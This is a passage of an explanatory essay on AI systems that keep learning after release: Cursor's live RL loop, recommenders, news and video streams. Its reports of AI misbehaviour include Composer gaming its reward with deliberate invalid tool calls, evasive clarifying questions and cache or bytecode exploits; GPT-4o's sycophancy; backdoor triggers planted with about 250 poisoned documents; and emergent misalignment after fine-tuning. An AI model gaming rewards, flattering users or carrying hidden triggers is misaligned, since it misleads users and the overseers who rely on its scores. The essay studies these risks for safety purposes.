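Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, in which different groups of users get different versions. The model's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3 per cent. Jackson and colleagues do not report the number of users, the length of the test or the margins of error. The training rewards reactions such as kept edits and fewer complaints, so those two results show that it worked as Cursor intended, but they are weaker evidence that the code improved.

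### Why the data has to be fresh

Cursor first used this kind of training on Tab, its autocomplete model, which handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain it with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

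0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 0.25, so a model that maximises its reward will stay silent unless it has at least a one-in-four chance of being right.

A reward differs from the training signal in news or video. There, the next word or frame is itself the correct answer, and the model's guess has no influence on it. A reward only scores what the model did, and says nothing about what it should have done instead. Training therefore has to estimate the gradient from the model's own attempts:

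∇J = 𝔼[R ∇log π(a|s)]

J is the average reward, R is the reward for one action, and π(a|s) is the probability that the model takes action a in situation s. The formula makes each action more likely in proportion to the reward it earned. It is correct only if the average, 𝔼, covers actions by the model being updated.

Suppose a model can directly adjust π, the share of cases in which it shows a certain suggestion, and that showing it earns R on average. The average reward over all cases is then πR, and its true slope with respect to π is R. The formula also gives R, because it multiplies π by R/π, where 1/π is the slope of log π. Now suppose the data comes from an older version that showed the suggestion half the time, while the current version shows it one time in ten. The estimate becomes 0.5 × R/0.1, or 5R, so the update is five times too strong. Corrections exist, but they tend to add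 noise to an already noisy signal.

Cursor therefore has to release each version before it can collect the data it needs to train the next one. For Tab, releasing a version and collecting new data took 1.5 to 2 hours. Composer's five-hour cycle is short enough that all or almost all of the data comes from the current model. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on data from earlier versions would make it easier to push a behavior past the point where it helps.

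The retraining cycle may have to get longer again. Programmers now usually respond within an hour of an edit, but a model that works alone for several hours will get feedback less often. That feedback should be clearer, because users will be judging a finished job.

The retrained Tab model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If both figures are relative changes and the number of opportunities stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1 per cent (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and nearly all of the improvement came from withholding suggestions that users would have rejected. This is useful in an autocomplete tool, and the reward was designed to encourage it.

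### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer learned to make invalid tool calls deliberately on tasks that it would probably fail. The model needs to call tools, for instance to read a file or run a command, and Cursor originally discarded the examples that contained an invalid call. In the formula above, discarding an example has the same effect as giving it a reward of zero. Suppose that success earns 1 and failure −1. A task with a 30 per cent chance of success then has an expected reward of −0.4, so an invalid call, which scores zero, is the better choice. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues do not say how they discovered the problem.

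Cursor describes a subtler hack in more detail. Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, and there was no penalty for code it didn't write. Composer learned to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit looked risky. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, so this change was harder to recognise as a fault. But the reward never made editing more attractive than asking, so the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function until the rate stabilised, though it hasn't published the new function.

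This hack is also a reason to interpret the A/B figure for kept edits cautiously. If the figure is a share of the edits made, a model could raise it by not attempting the hard ones.

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, because the model can exploit a flaw anywhere in the system, from data collection to the calculation of the reward. But they argue that the hacking is also more likely to be caught. In a simulated task, the score is the only check on the model, whereas real users want their work done and object when it isn't, so their complaints can reveal the flaw being exploited.

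Simulated training also produces hacks. In one type of exercise, a later version of Composer had to rebuild a feature that had been removed from a program. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how the model found a leftover cache from a type-checking tool and worked out its format to recover a deleted function signature. In another case, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party interface. No customers were involved, and Cursor found both hacks with automated monitoring tools. Monitoring also caught the clarifying questions. The published cases are good evidence for watching a model's behavior closely, but they do not show that users caught any of these problems.

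The company's argument also depends on the reward capturing what users want. The reward comes fairly close in programming, since code that doesn't run annoys the person who asked for it. It is less reliable in conversation, where people may like an answer because of its flaws.

### When users reward the fault

Meta trained its chatbot to earn heart emojis. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a model that predicts whether a reply will receive a heart, which about one message in a thousand does. They used its prediction as a reward alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, weighted 0.7 and 0.3. In a live test, giving hearts a weight of 0.1 raised the number of hearts by 9.7 per cent, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28 per cent. The replies became more positive and bubbly, while scores for helpfulness and safety fell.

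People often use a heart to end a chat warmly, and when the model was trained too strongly to earn hearts, it learned to close its replies with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" The predictor also gave justified refusals lower scores, because users seldom respond to a refusal with a heart. Filtering such examples out of its training data made little difference, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias. The version with the worst side effects scored highest on hearts.

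A more serious case occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI released a GPT-4o update to all ChatGPT users that made the model sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, for instance through flattery or agreement. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

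The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of the model's memory of each user, and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose, for example, that the primary reward gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, while predicted thumbs-up gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs-up score has weight λ, the totals are 1.0 + 0.5λ and 0.8 + 0.9λ. Training favours the flattering answer once λ exceeds 0.5, even though the primary reward has not changed.

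OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not mention sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy specifically, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. The company relied on the evaluations and A/B test over its testers' impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

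The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy, to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a release even when the A/B results look good, and to offer some new versions to volunteers first.

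Cursor's claim was about half right in this episode. Real use did expose the fault within days, but only once everyone had the model. The smaller group of users who tried it before its release had approved of it, which helped to get it released. People had assembled and reviewed the GPT-4o update, which was one of a handful of major ones in a year and not the product of a live loop. In the four days between the start of the release and the start of the rollback, a live loop with a five-hour cycle could have produced about nineteen more versions, each trained on reactions to the one before.

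A slower loop leaves more room for judgement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the models behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, developed between January 2024 and September 2025. Trained annotators compared replies, and their preferences were the main reward. Predictions of whether users would continue the chat or give a thumbs-up only helped to select training examples, because the data on users' behavior remained noisy even after heavy filtering. Seven of the eight publicly released versions increased engagement in week-long A/B tests. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6 to 5.8 per cent over the project. But the stated goal was engagement, and annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, so this design doesn't rule out flattery either.

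A model can also learn from users' reactions without a numerical reward. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the message that a user sends after a reply, which may point out a mistake or ask for a different style. The method compares the model's original behavior with how it would have responded if it had already seen that message, and trains it towards the second version. Training on real conversations in this way improved instruction-following without harming other abilities. The method also gets more information from a written complaint than it would from a thumbs-down. But users sometimes object to correct answers, and a model that gives in when it sees such objections could learn to give in before anyone objects.

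Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a much older warning about learning from users, but a less informative one. Microsoft launched it on Twitter in March 2016, promising that it would get smarter the more people chatted with it. Within a day, users had it posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline. The company apologized two days after the launch (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). According to The Johns Hopkins News-Letter's *Microsoft creates human like chatbot* (2016), people could make Tay repeat any text by writing "repeat after me", which requires no learning. Microsoft does not appear to have published how Tay learned, whether its weights changed during that day, or which of the offensive posts were more than repetition, so the case shows how strangers will treat a chatbot but provides very little evidence about updating weights.

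### Recommenders that learn within the hour

Fast updating has worked at large scale for years on a narrower task, choosing which song, video or advertisement to show next. *Inherit4Rec* (2026) describes training these recommender systems step by step on streams of clicks, views and purchases as normal industrial practice. *TAGR* (2026) describes one such system, which selects advertisements in live broadcasts for the Chinese video company Kuaishou and serves more than 400 million people a day.

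Yandex Music's *Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes in full how the service retrains SONA, the model that picks the next track from a listener's history of plays, skips and likes. The system groups a listener's actions into a session, waits at least 15 minutes so that the records are complete, and sends the session to the training process. New weights reach listeners every 10 minutes. The median time from an action to the release of a model trained on it is 45 minutes, and for 99 per cent of actions it is no more than an hour.

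Much of the engineering goes into keeping the data reliable. Each training example has to contain the exact listening history the model had when it made its choice, for much the same reason that Cursor wants data from the current model. Filters remove bots, fraud and sessions in which an experimental model chose the music, because SONA would otherwise learn from the results of other models' choices. A recommender partly creates its own stream, since people can only react to what it plays them. News and video from a fixed camera also change, but not as a result of a model learning from them.

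In a live test on smart speakers, SONA increased the number of active users by 4.53 per cent and listening time by 6.30 per cent. That test compared a new design with the old one, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from fast updates. In *Monolith*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022) tested the speed of updating separately at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen clicked item above a randomly chosen unclicked one.

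| Time between updates | AUC with updates, % | AUC without updates, % |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66 | 79.42 |
| 1 hour | 79.78 | 79.44 |
| 30 minutes | 79.80 | 79.43 |

These results come from a simulation on a week of public advertising data. Most of the benefit came from updating at all, and shortening the interval between updates from one hour to 30 minutes added almost nothing. In a week-long live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, online training improved AUC by 14 to 18 per cent over batch training. The two results differ greatly, and the benefit may depend heavily on how out of date the comparison model is.

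ByteDance updates different parts of its model at different speeds. Most of the model is a huge table with a list of numbers for each user, video or other item, and changed entries go live every minute or so. The neural network that combines these numbers changes more slowly, and a new copy goes live once a day. *Memory Layer* (Na, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports an even faster route for Instagram Reels, where the numbers that describe a new video now reach the live system in about 20 seconds instead of five minutes. This split between fast and slow parts resembles Google's Nested Learning, but a recommender's table has a labelled row for each item, which a language model's weights lack.

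Recommending music is also an easier task than generating text. SONA can only choose tracks from a catalogue, and listeners show within minutes whether they like one, so a bad update mostly means a worse playlist. A language model can write anything, and the harm from bad advice may never appear in user feedback. Even for music, the result depends on what the company rewards. In an early experiment with a related system, Yandex doubled the weight on predicted likes. The gain in likes rose from 6.56 to 11.93 per cent, while the gain in active users fell from 1.83 to 1.53 per cent.

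## Keeping false, planted and private material out of the stream

Yandex removes bots, fraud and experimental sessions from its data before its music recommender learns from it. A system that learns from news or live video also needs to screen items before training on them. Screening is harder for these sources because a false news report can look just like a true one and a camera records whoever walks past.

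| What comes in | What the model may learn from it | The screen most likely to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| An honest error that the outlet later corrects | A wrong fact, and conclusions that depend on it | A holding period, if someone checks for corrections before training |
| A planted story | A false account of a subject that few others cover, or a hidden response to a certain phrase | Source lists, and a check that independent outlets agree |
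| Text written by an earlier model | That model's mistakes, and less and less about rare subjects | Records of where each text came from |
| A scene staged for a camera | A false pattern, for example that anyone in a courier's uniform may walk in | A second sensor, or a person who reviews the clip |
| Personal data | Faces, phone numbers and habits of people who never agreed | Removal before training |

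Accurate and well-meant material can also shift a model's values, but no check on truth or origin would catch that.

### How little planted text it takes

Most early research on data poisoning, planting material in training data to change what a model learns, assumed that an attacker could get the material in. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) tested that assumption on ten image collections. The collections were lists of web addresses, so a picture could change between the day a curator listed it and the day a developer downloaded it. For $1,000, an attacker could have bought control of 0.02 to 0.79 per cent of the images in each collection. In a simulation, 1,000 planted images in a collection of 400 million made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60 per cent of the time. The researchers found no sign that anyone had done this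 in practice.

Two years later, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much planted text it takes to poison a language model. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the training text. The documents were meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

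One hundred planted documents were too few for the attack to work, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would have made large models much harder to poison.

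Souly and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to updating from a stream, because it modified a finished model. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama assistant to comply with harmful requests when a trigger phrase was present. The attack's success again depended on the number of planted examples, and raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Without the trigger the model behaved normally, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would probably not have noticed the attack.

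Some reports overstate how broadly the finding applies. The Czech Centrum.cz article *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* presents 250 documents as enough to get a piece of information into a model of any size. Souly and colleagues tested whether a trigger could make a model produce gibberish, switch from English to German, or comply with harmful requests. They did not test whether a model would adopt a false belief. An unusual trigger rarely appears in clean text, so that text contains little to counteract the planted behavior. A false claim about a widely reported battle would compete with thousands of accurate accounts and would presumably need far more than 250 documents.

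The experiments also don't show how an effect would build up in a stream. 250 documents spread over a year is about five a week, which a screen could easily miss. But Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened one of their triggers, so the effect of each week's documents might fade before the next ones arrive. They did not test whether triggers planted in pretraining would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

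### What the Pravda network has achieved

The best-known suspected attempt to plant stories for language models is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites with no connection to the newspaper. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the network had 150 domains aimed at 49 countries and published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people read them. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, suggested that the articles were meant for chatbots, and the tactic became known as "LLM grooming".

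In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published a test of ten chatbots. According to The Decoder, it used 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false claims in 33 per cent of their answers.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed study, disputes both the figure and the explanation. Its authors object that NewsGuard did not publish its full list of questions, chose obscure ones, and counted answers that mentioned a claim only to flag it as disinformation. They asked four chatbots 13 questions, several times each and from two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 5 per cent supported a false claim and 8 per cent cited a Pravda site. The citations appeared in answers to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories, and none appeared in answers to questions about widely debunked claims. The researchers therefore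 blame data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing.

Three studies from 2026 help explain why the figures vary so much. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) deliberately chose its questions from data voids. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that the think tank Demos tested claims made by a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) looked at what AI assistants cited in answers about Latvia's parliamentary election.

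| Study | Answers | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | 416, from four chatbots | 5% supported a false claim |
| Demos | 3,000, from five models | About 17% supported or amplified a claim, 52% rebutted it |
| GDI | 256, from two models | About 70% repeated a contested or false claim |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | 18,263, from four assistants | Hostile-state sources cited in 34.6% of Russian answers, 9.8% of English and 4.0% of Latvian |

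The rate is highest where GDI asked only about subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. But the models did not always present the claims they repeated as true. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 per cent of the answers that repeated a claim, and Mistral Large in 48 per cent. Most of the answers the Latvian study examined were factual. Of the hostile citations it counted, it attributes only 1 per cent to the Pravda network and most of the rest to openly Russian state media and institutions. On this evidence, the network is a small part of the problem for ordinary users, and the language they ask in may matter more.

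The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* nevertheless estimates that people in the European Union see at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine each month. The project multiplied several rough estimates, including how many people use chatbots for news and how often they search for Ukraine, so an error in any one of them changes the total by the same proportion.

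These studies all examine answers, many of which relied on web search, so they can't show that the network has changed a model's weights. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) comes closer by searching Common Crawl, the web archive behind many training sets. It found that archived English-language Pravda pages had grown from 37 in November 2024 to about 40,000 a year later. A single monthly crawl contains roughly 2 billion pages.

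It remains unknown whether any model learned from those pages. DFRLab tested Llama 3.1 405B, but that model's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. DFRLab therefore used older propaganda, giving the model the opening of an article and letting it continue. The model reproduced almost word for word a January 2023 article from the Russian state outlet RT, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. But it could not reproduce anything from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages. Archiving a page therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can reproduce it. Reproducing an article also doesn't prove that a model will repeat its claims when someone asks an ordinary question.

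The dispute between grooming and data voids matters less than it seems for a system that learns. A void explains why a false story gets through, and a campaign can exploit a void or even create one. If the only articles about a village report that Russian troops have captured it, next-word training will teach the model that claim. The claim also resembles the trigger phrases in the poisoning experiments, since nothing else in the data contradicts it. A small number of documents might therefore be enough, but that would need testing.

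### Text written by earlier models

The Pravda network uses AI tools, and so do many honest publishers. A model that learns from today's web will therefore train on text written by other models, including earlier versions of itself. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of models, each on the previous one's output. Quality declined with each generation, and the rare parts of the original data disappeared first.

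The reason is simple sampling. Suppose 1 per cent of news articles concern a small country, and a model that has learned this writes 100 articles. The chance that none of them mentions the country is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If the next model learns only from those 100 articles, there is a 37 per cent chance that its training data never mentions the country, in which case its output won't either. If the country does appear, there is a similar risk of losing it in the next round.

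Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that model collapse depends on discarding the old data. When they added each generation's output to the original data instead of replacing it, the models did not collapse. In a simple mathematical model, the error grew without limit when the data was replaced but stayed below a fixed limit when it accumulated. In the example above, an original article about the small country would stay in the collection no matter how many synthetic ones were added.

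Real training is closer to accumulation, because developers keep their old datasets. A system that learns from a stream and stores nothing is closer to replacement, although journalists keep adding first-hand reports. Model-written text isn't always harmful. In their replay experiments, Marek and colleagues used it to preserve what a model already knew. A sensible precaution is to keep a dated store of human writing for replay and to record where new text comes from. A developer can recognise its own model's output by logging it, but can't use this method for text from other developers' models.

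Copying can also spread errors faster than it removes rare facts. If an assistant misstates a casualty figure and ten websites publish its answer, the data for the next update contains ten sources for the mistake.

### Judging items one at a time

Before offline training, a developer can compare documents across the whole dataset and remove a suspicious group together. A screen on a live stream has to judge each item when it arrives. Evidence that a story is false or planted, such as a denial or the discovery that forty sites posted the same text within an hour, often comes later. The screen also has to catch items that are harmless individually but harmful together. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* makes this point about deliberate attacks. A company that offers fine-tuning can filter a customer's entire dataset, but an attacker can give a continually learning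 model the same material piece by piece in conversation.

The essay also argues that continual learning weakens a safeguard applied in pretraining. Developers can remove dangerous material, such as technical texts on biological weapons, from the pretraining data so that the model never learns it. The essay cites O'Brien and colleagues, who found this to be the strongest current defence against fine-tuning a model to make it harmful. A frozen model can still read such a text if someone puts it in the input, but it can combine only a limited amount at once and keeps nothing afterwards. A model that keeps learning could gradually recover what its developer removed. It could also recover information about the safeguards themselves, which a misaligned model might use to get around them.

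As a partial safeguard, the developer can switch off weight updates while the system answers a question about a flagged page, so that the system uses the page without learning from it. The user still gets an up-to-date answer, but this only works if the page can be recognised as a problem when viewed on its own.

### A false report at nine o'clock

Suppose a news agency publishes a false report at 09:00 on Monday and corrects it at 15:00. A system updates its weights every five hours, the interval Cursor achieved with its coding model, and Monday's updates run at 06:00, 11:00, 16:00 and 21:00. For simplicity, assume each update takes no time and includes everything the screen has released.

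| Policy | False report enters the weights | Correction enters the weights | A true report from 09:00 enters the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hold | Monday 11:00 | Monday 16:00 | Monday 11:00 |
| Every item waits 24 hours | Tuesday 12:00 | Tuesday 17:00 | Tuesday 12:00 |
| Every item waits 24 hours, and the system checks for corrections before training | Never | Tuesday 12:00, with the corrected story | Tuesday 12:00 |

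Without a hold, the model learns the false report and keeps it for five hours. Moving the updates to other times would not help, because the correction comes six hours after the report and an update always falls in between. If the agency had corrected itself after two hours, an update would have had a 40 per cent chance of falling in the gap. Traces of the error may also remain after the 16:00 update.

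The second row shows that delay alone doesn't help. If every item waits in a queue for a day, the false report still arrives before its correction, and the model is wrong for the same five hours, a day later. The hold works when the system uses the extra day to look for corrections and link them to the original report. Linking is easy if the agency marks the old article as withdrawn, but much harder if a different outlet publishes the denial under a new headline.

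Wikipedia offers some evidence on how long to wait. Developers train on regular copies of the encyclopedia, and Carlini and colleagues estimated that a well-timed attacker could have placed malicious edits in 6.5 per cent of the English articles in a copy before editors undid them. They proposed holding each copy back to allow time for corrections from trusted moderators. Editors had undone 50 per cent of bad edits after five minutes and 90 per cent after a day, so a one-day hold would leave a fifth as many in the copy as a five-minute hold. These figures include only bad edits that somebody eventually caught. Articles that get little attention and languages with few moderators would need a longer hold.

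Holding items back also delays true news. With updates every five hours, an item takes two and a half hours on average to reach the weights, and a 24-hour hold raises this to 26 and a half. An assistant can make up for most of this delay by retrieving recent news. It may then repeat the false story at 10:00, but by 16:00 the same search should also find the correction.

A hold works poorly for some other streams. Cursor needs to train on users' reactions to the current version of its model, and after a 24-hour hold those reactions would be to a version about five releases old. A hold also fails against a planted story in a data void, because no correction ever comes.

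### What the other screens cost

A source list is the fastest screen because the system can admit or reject an article without delay by looking up its domain. GDI tested a list of 191 sites on Claude's web search. Without the list, the sites appeared in the results for 30 of 34 matched answers, and with it they appeared for only one. But agreement with the contested claims hardly differed, at 10 of 34 answers in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to show that the list had no effect, though the results suggest that the claims can also reach a model through unlisted sites.

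A list of approved outlets is stricter and delays news more. If only a village newspaper has covered a flood, the story will not reach the model until an approved outlet picks it up, which may never happen. Lists also need constant maintenance, since a campaign can register new domains faster than researchers can identify them.

Provenance records contain each item's origin, the time it arrived, and often a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if any part of the item does. They add almost no delay. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers of the ten image collections, six collections added hashes so that developers could detect changed images. But strict checking discards a lot of good data. In one collection, 2.9 million of the original 3.3 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Many of the others had presumably just been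 resized or converted to another format.

News articles also change during the day as reporters add details, so a useful record has to keep each version. Even a perfect record shows only who published an article and when, not whether it is true. The other screens still need this record, because nobody can withdraw a story or count its sources without knowing where it came from.

Requiring agreement between outlets takes longer, and it works only if they reached the story separately. Let p be the probability that an outlet's report is wrong, and c the probability that two outlets took it from the same place. The probability that both are wrong is

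c·p + (1 − c)·p²

If each outlet's error rate, p, is 2 per cent and the outlets are always independent, both are wrong once in 2,500 reports. If half of the pairs share an origin, both are wrong about once in 100, and most of the benefit of checking a second outlet is lost. The Pravda network is an extreme case of shared origin. Its sites publish no original reporting and collect material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to NewsGuard, cited in Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Agreement among 150 such sites is no stronger evidence than one report. Lawfare describes how repetition on fringe sites can carry a story into search results, where AI systems pick it up.

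A system can estimate c by looking for shared phrases, quotations and links. In GDI's test, Claude did something similar with a false claim that Russia had captured a village, noting that every report it had found cited the Russian defence ministry. News agencies can cause the same problem unintentionally, since hundreds of newspapers may print one agency's mistake. Waiting for a second independent report mainly delays exclusives and local news, where one may take days to appear.

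The last screen checks what the system retained. If the system writes notes, a filter can check each one in seconds before it is saved, and can catch a harmful conclusion drawn from several innocent articles. If the system updates its weights instead, the developer can find only the errors it thinks to test for. Some of the damage can be repaired. A developer that saves checkpoints can restore an earlier one, and the poisoning experiments showed that clean training can weaken a planted behaviour. DFRLab therefore overstates the problem when it says that only a full and very expensive retraining will fix harmful content in the weights. Still, screening before the update is much cheaper than any repair.

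### Strangers in front of the camera

Most methods of screening news have no close equivalent for live video. There is no rival outlet to compare a home robot's footage with, and nobody issues a correction when a scene turns out to be staged. The training signal does not reveal staging either, because the frames of a staged scene really did follow each other. If someone in a courier's uniform walks through the door every morning for a week while the owner is out, the model learns that this is normal.

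A signature from the camera can show that nobody altered the footage after it was recorded, but not that the event was genuine. The door lock's record might show this by confirming that no one with a key let the visitor in. The developer can also limit how much any one place or day contributes to an update, though this slows learning from genuine material too. These suggestions are extrapolations, since the poisoning experiments described above used text and still images, not video.

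Personal data is a problem even when everything in the video is true. Camera glasses record people on a bus before anyone can ask for their consent, so only the owner can agree in advance. A home camera also records guests, children and carers. Data-protection law adds further duties, but the technical difficulty would exist without it.

Blurring faces before training is the obvious way to protect privacy, and it takes only a fraction of a second. But it has to work on nearly every frame. Someone visible for ten seconds appears in 300 frames at 30 frames a second, so a detector that finds 99 per cent of faces would leave an average of three frames unblurred. In practice misses tend to cluster, and the detector might miss one person throughout because of a hat or an odd angle. A voice, a way of walking or a front door can also identify someone whose face is hidden. Stronger removal, such as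 keeping only the positions of objects, protects people better but discards much of what a video model is supposed to learn.

Holding footage for a day before training gives a visitor time to ask for a recording to be deleted, but it weakens privacy overall because the system has to store footage of everyone else for that day too. Replay has the same problem because it needs a lasting store of old clips. A system that uses frames only as input and discards them within minutes avoids both problems, but it learns nothing from the frames.

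Deleting a recording after training doesn't remove its effect on the weights. This is a practical concern for text, where DFRLab found that Llama 3.1 405B, given a company's name, reliably produced the phone number and web address from a press release. Someone had chosen to publish those business details, but next-word training doesn't distinguish them from a private number. With video, a frame of a stranger contributes to the same weights as thousands of other frames, and there is no record of whose footage contributed what. Knowledge that a network seems to have lost can remain in its inner layers, so forgetting doesn't solve the problem. A separate adapter for each household would at least let an owner delete everything learned there at once, including anything about the neighbours.

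## How later learning can undo safety training

Screening keeps some false, planted and private material out of a stream, but a model can also become less safe by learning from material that is true, lawful and well meant. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests and behave honestly adjusts the same weights that store its other abilities. These weights are not divided into separate sets for safety and capability, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), so later learning can make a model forget its safety training as well as its old skills.

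Safety training is among the last things to change a frozen model's weights, and nothing that happens after release can undo it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this the "last-mover advantage" and predicts that continual learning will remove it.

Whether safety training remains the last stage of training depends on how the developer updates the model. When Öncel and colleagues trained models on recent web pages, they updated the base model and then repeated the post-training, so a developer who does the same can still put safety training last. Cursor's loop trains the released model directly, so the model's most recent training is always on a batch of users' reactions. A developer could hardly repeat all of post-training every five hours. According to the keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, post-training is too large and expensive a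 part of building a model for developers to do repeatedly at all.

### Harmless data, weaker refusals

In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model on harmless, commonly used datasets can weaken its safety training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) treats this as a structural property of fine-tuning, because changes to the weights can do damage even when the training text is harmless. *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) summarises later work that offers a partial explanation. Safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, for instance by teaching the model to open with a refusal. Fine-tuning on thousands of examples that all begin by helping the user could weaken that habit, even if none of them is dangerous.

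The keynote gives another example that is closer to learning from news. Jack Morris trained GPT-OSS-20b, an open assistant model from OpenAI, on a small collection of web text to turn it back into something like a base model, which doesn't reliably refuse harmful requests. News articles are also ordinary text, so training a finished assistant directly on them might have a similar effect. But Morris did this deliberately, and smaller updates or replay might avoid the problem.

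Training on harmful data undoes refusals much faster than training on harmless data. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), ten harmful examples were enough to rapidly degrade the internal patterns that a Llama model with 8 billion weights uses to refuse requests. *RefusalGuard* concludes that ordinary forgetting does not fully explain the loss. If so, methods designed to preserve performance on old tasks may not preserve refusals.

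### When a narrow lesson spreads

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse in areas that the training data did not cover. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20 per cent of a selected set of ordinary questions, sometimes recommending crimes or claiming that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave no such answers. With GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers was about 50 per cent. The researchers first reported this effect in February 2025 and call it emergent misalignment.

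The effect did not appear when the researchers trained models on secure code, or on the same insecure code in conversations where the user asked for it, for example to use in teaching. They therefore suspect that the assistant's apparent intent in the examples matters more than the code itself.

The models trained on insecure code became broadly misaligned but usually still refused openly harmful requests, so a developer who watches only the refusal rate could miss the problem. Models trained to comply with such requests did not show the same broad misalignment. Stopping training early would not reliably help, because in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, signs of misalignment appeared after about 40 training steps, while the model was still getting better at the coding task.

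A stream of news or video contains few examples of an assistant harming its user, so this experiment is a poor model of what such a stream would do. Most of the datasets that cause the effect are at least partly synthetic. One study that used incorrect answers written by people found broad misalignment, but the misalignment was closely tied to incoherent output. The risk is greater for systems that learn from rewards. Training on examples of reward hacking has produced emergent misalignment, and a live training loop can generate such examples by itself. Cursor's Composer learned two ways of avoiding a bad score, although nothing in Cursor's account suggests that this affected its behavior elsewhere.

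It is still unclear how predictable or lasting emergent misalignment is. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that a model is more likely to answer a question badly the closer the question is to the training data in the model's internal representation. This agrees with Betley and colleagues' finding that their models gave more misaligned answers when they had to format them as Python code. Developers might use this closeness to estimate where a bad lesson will spread. But the evidence so far comes only from supervised fine-tuning, while live products such as Composer use reinforcement learning.

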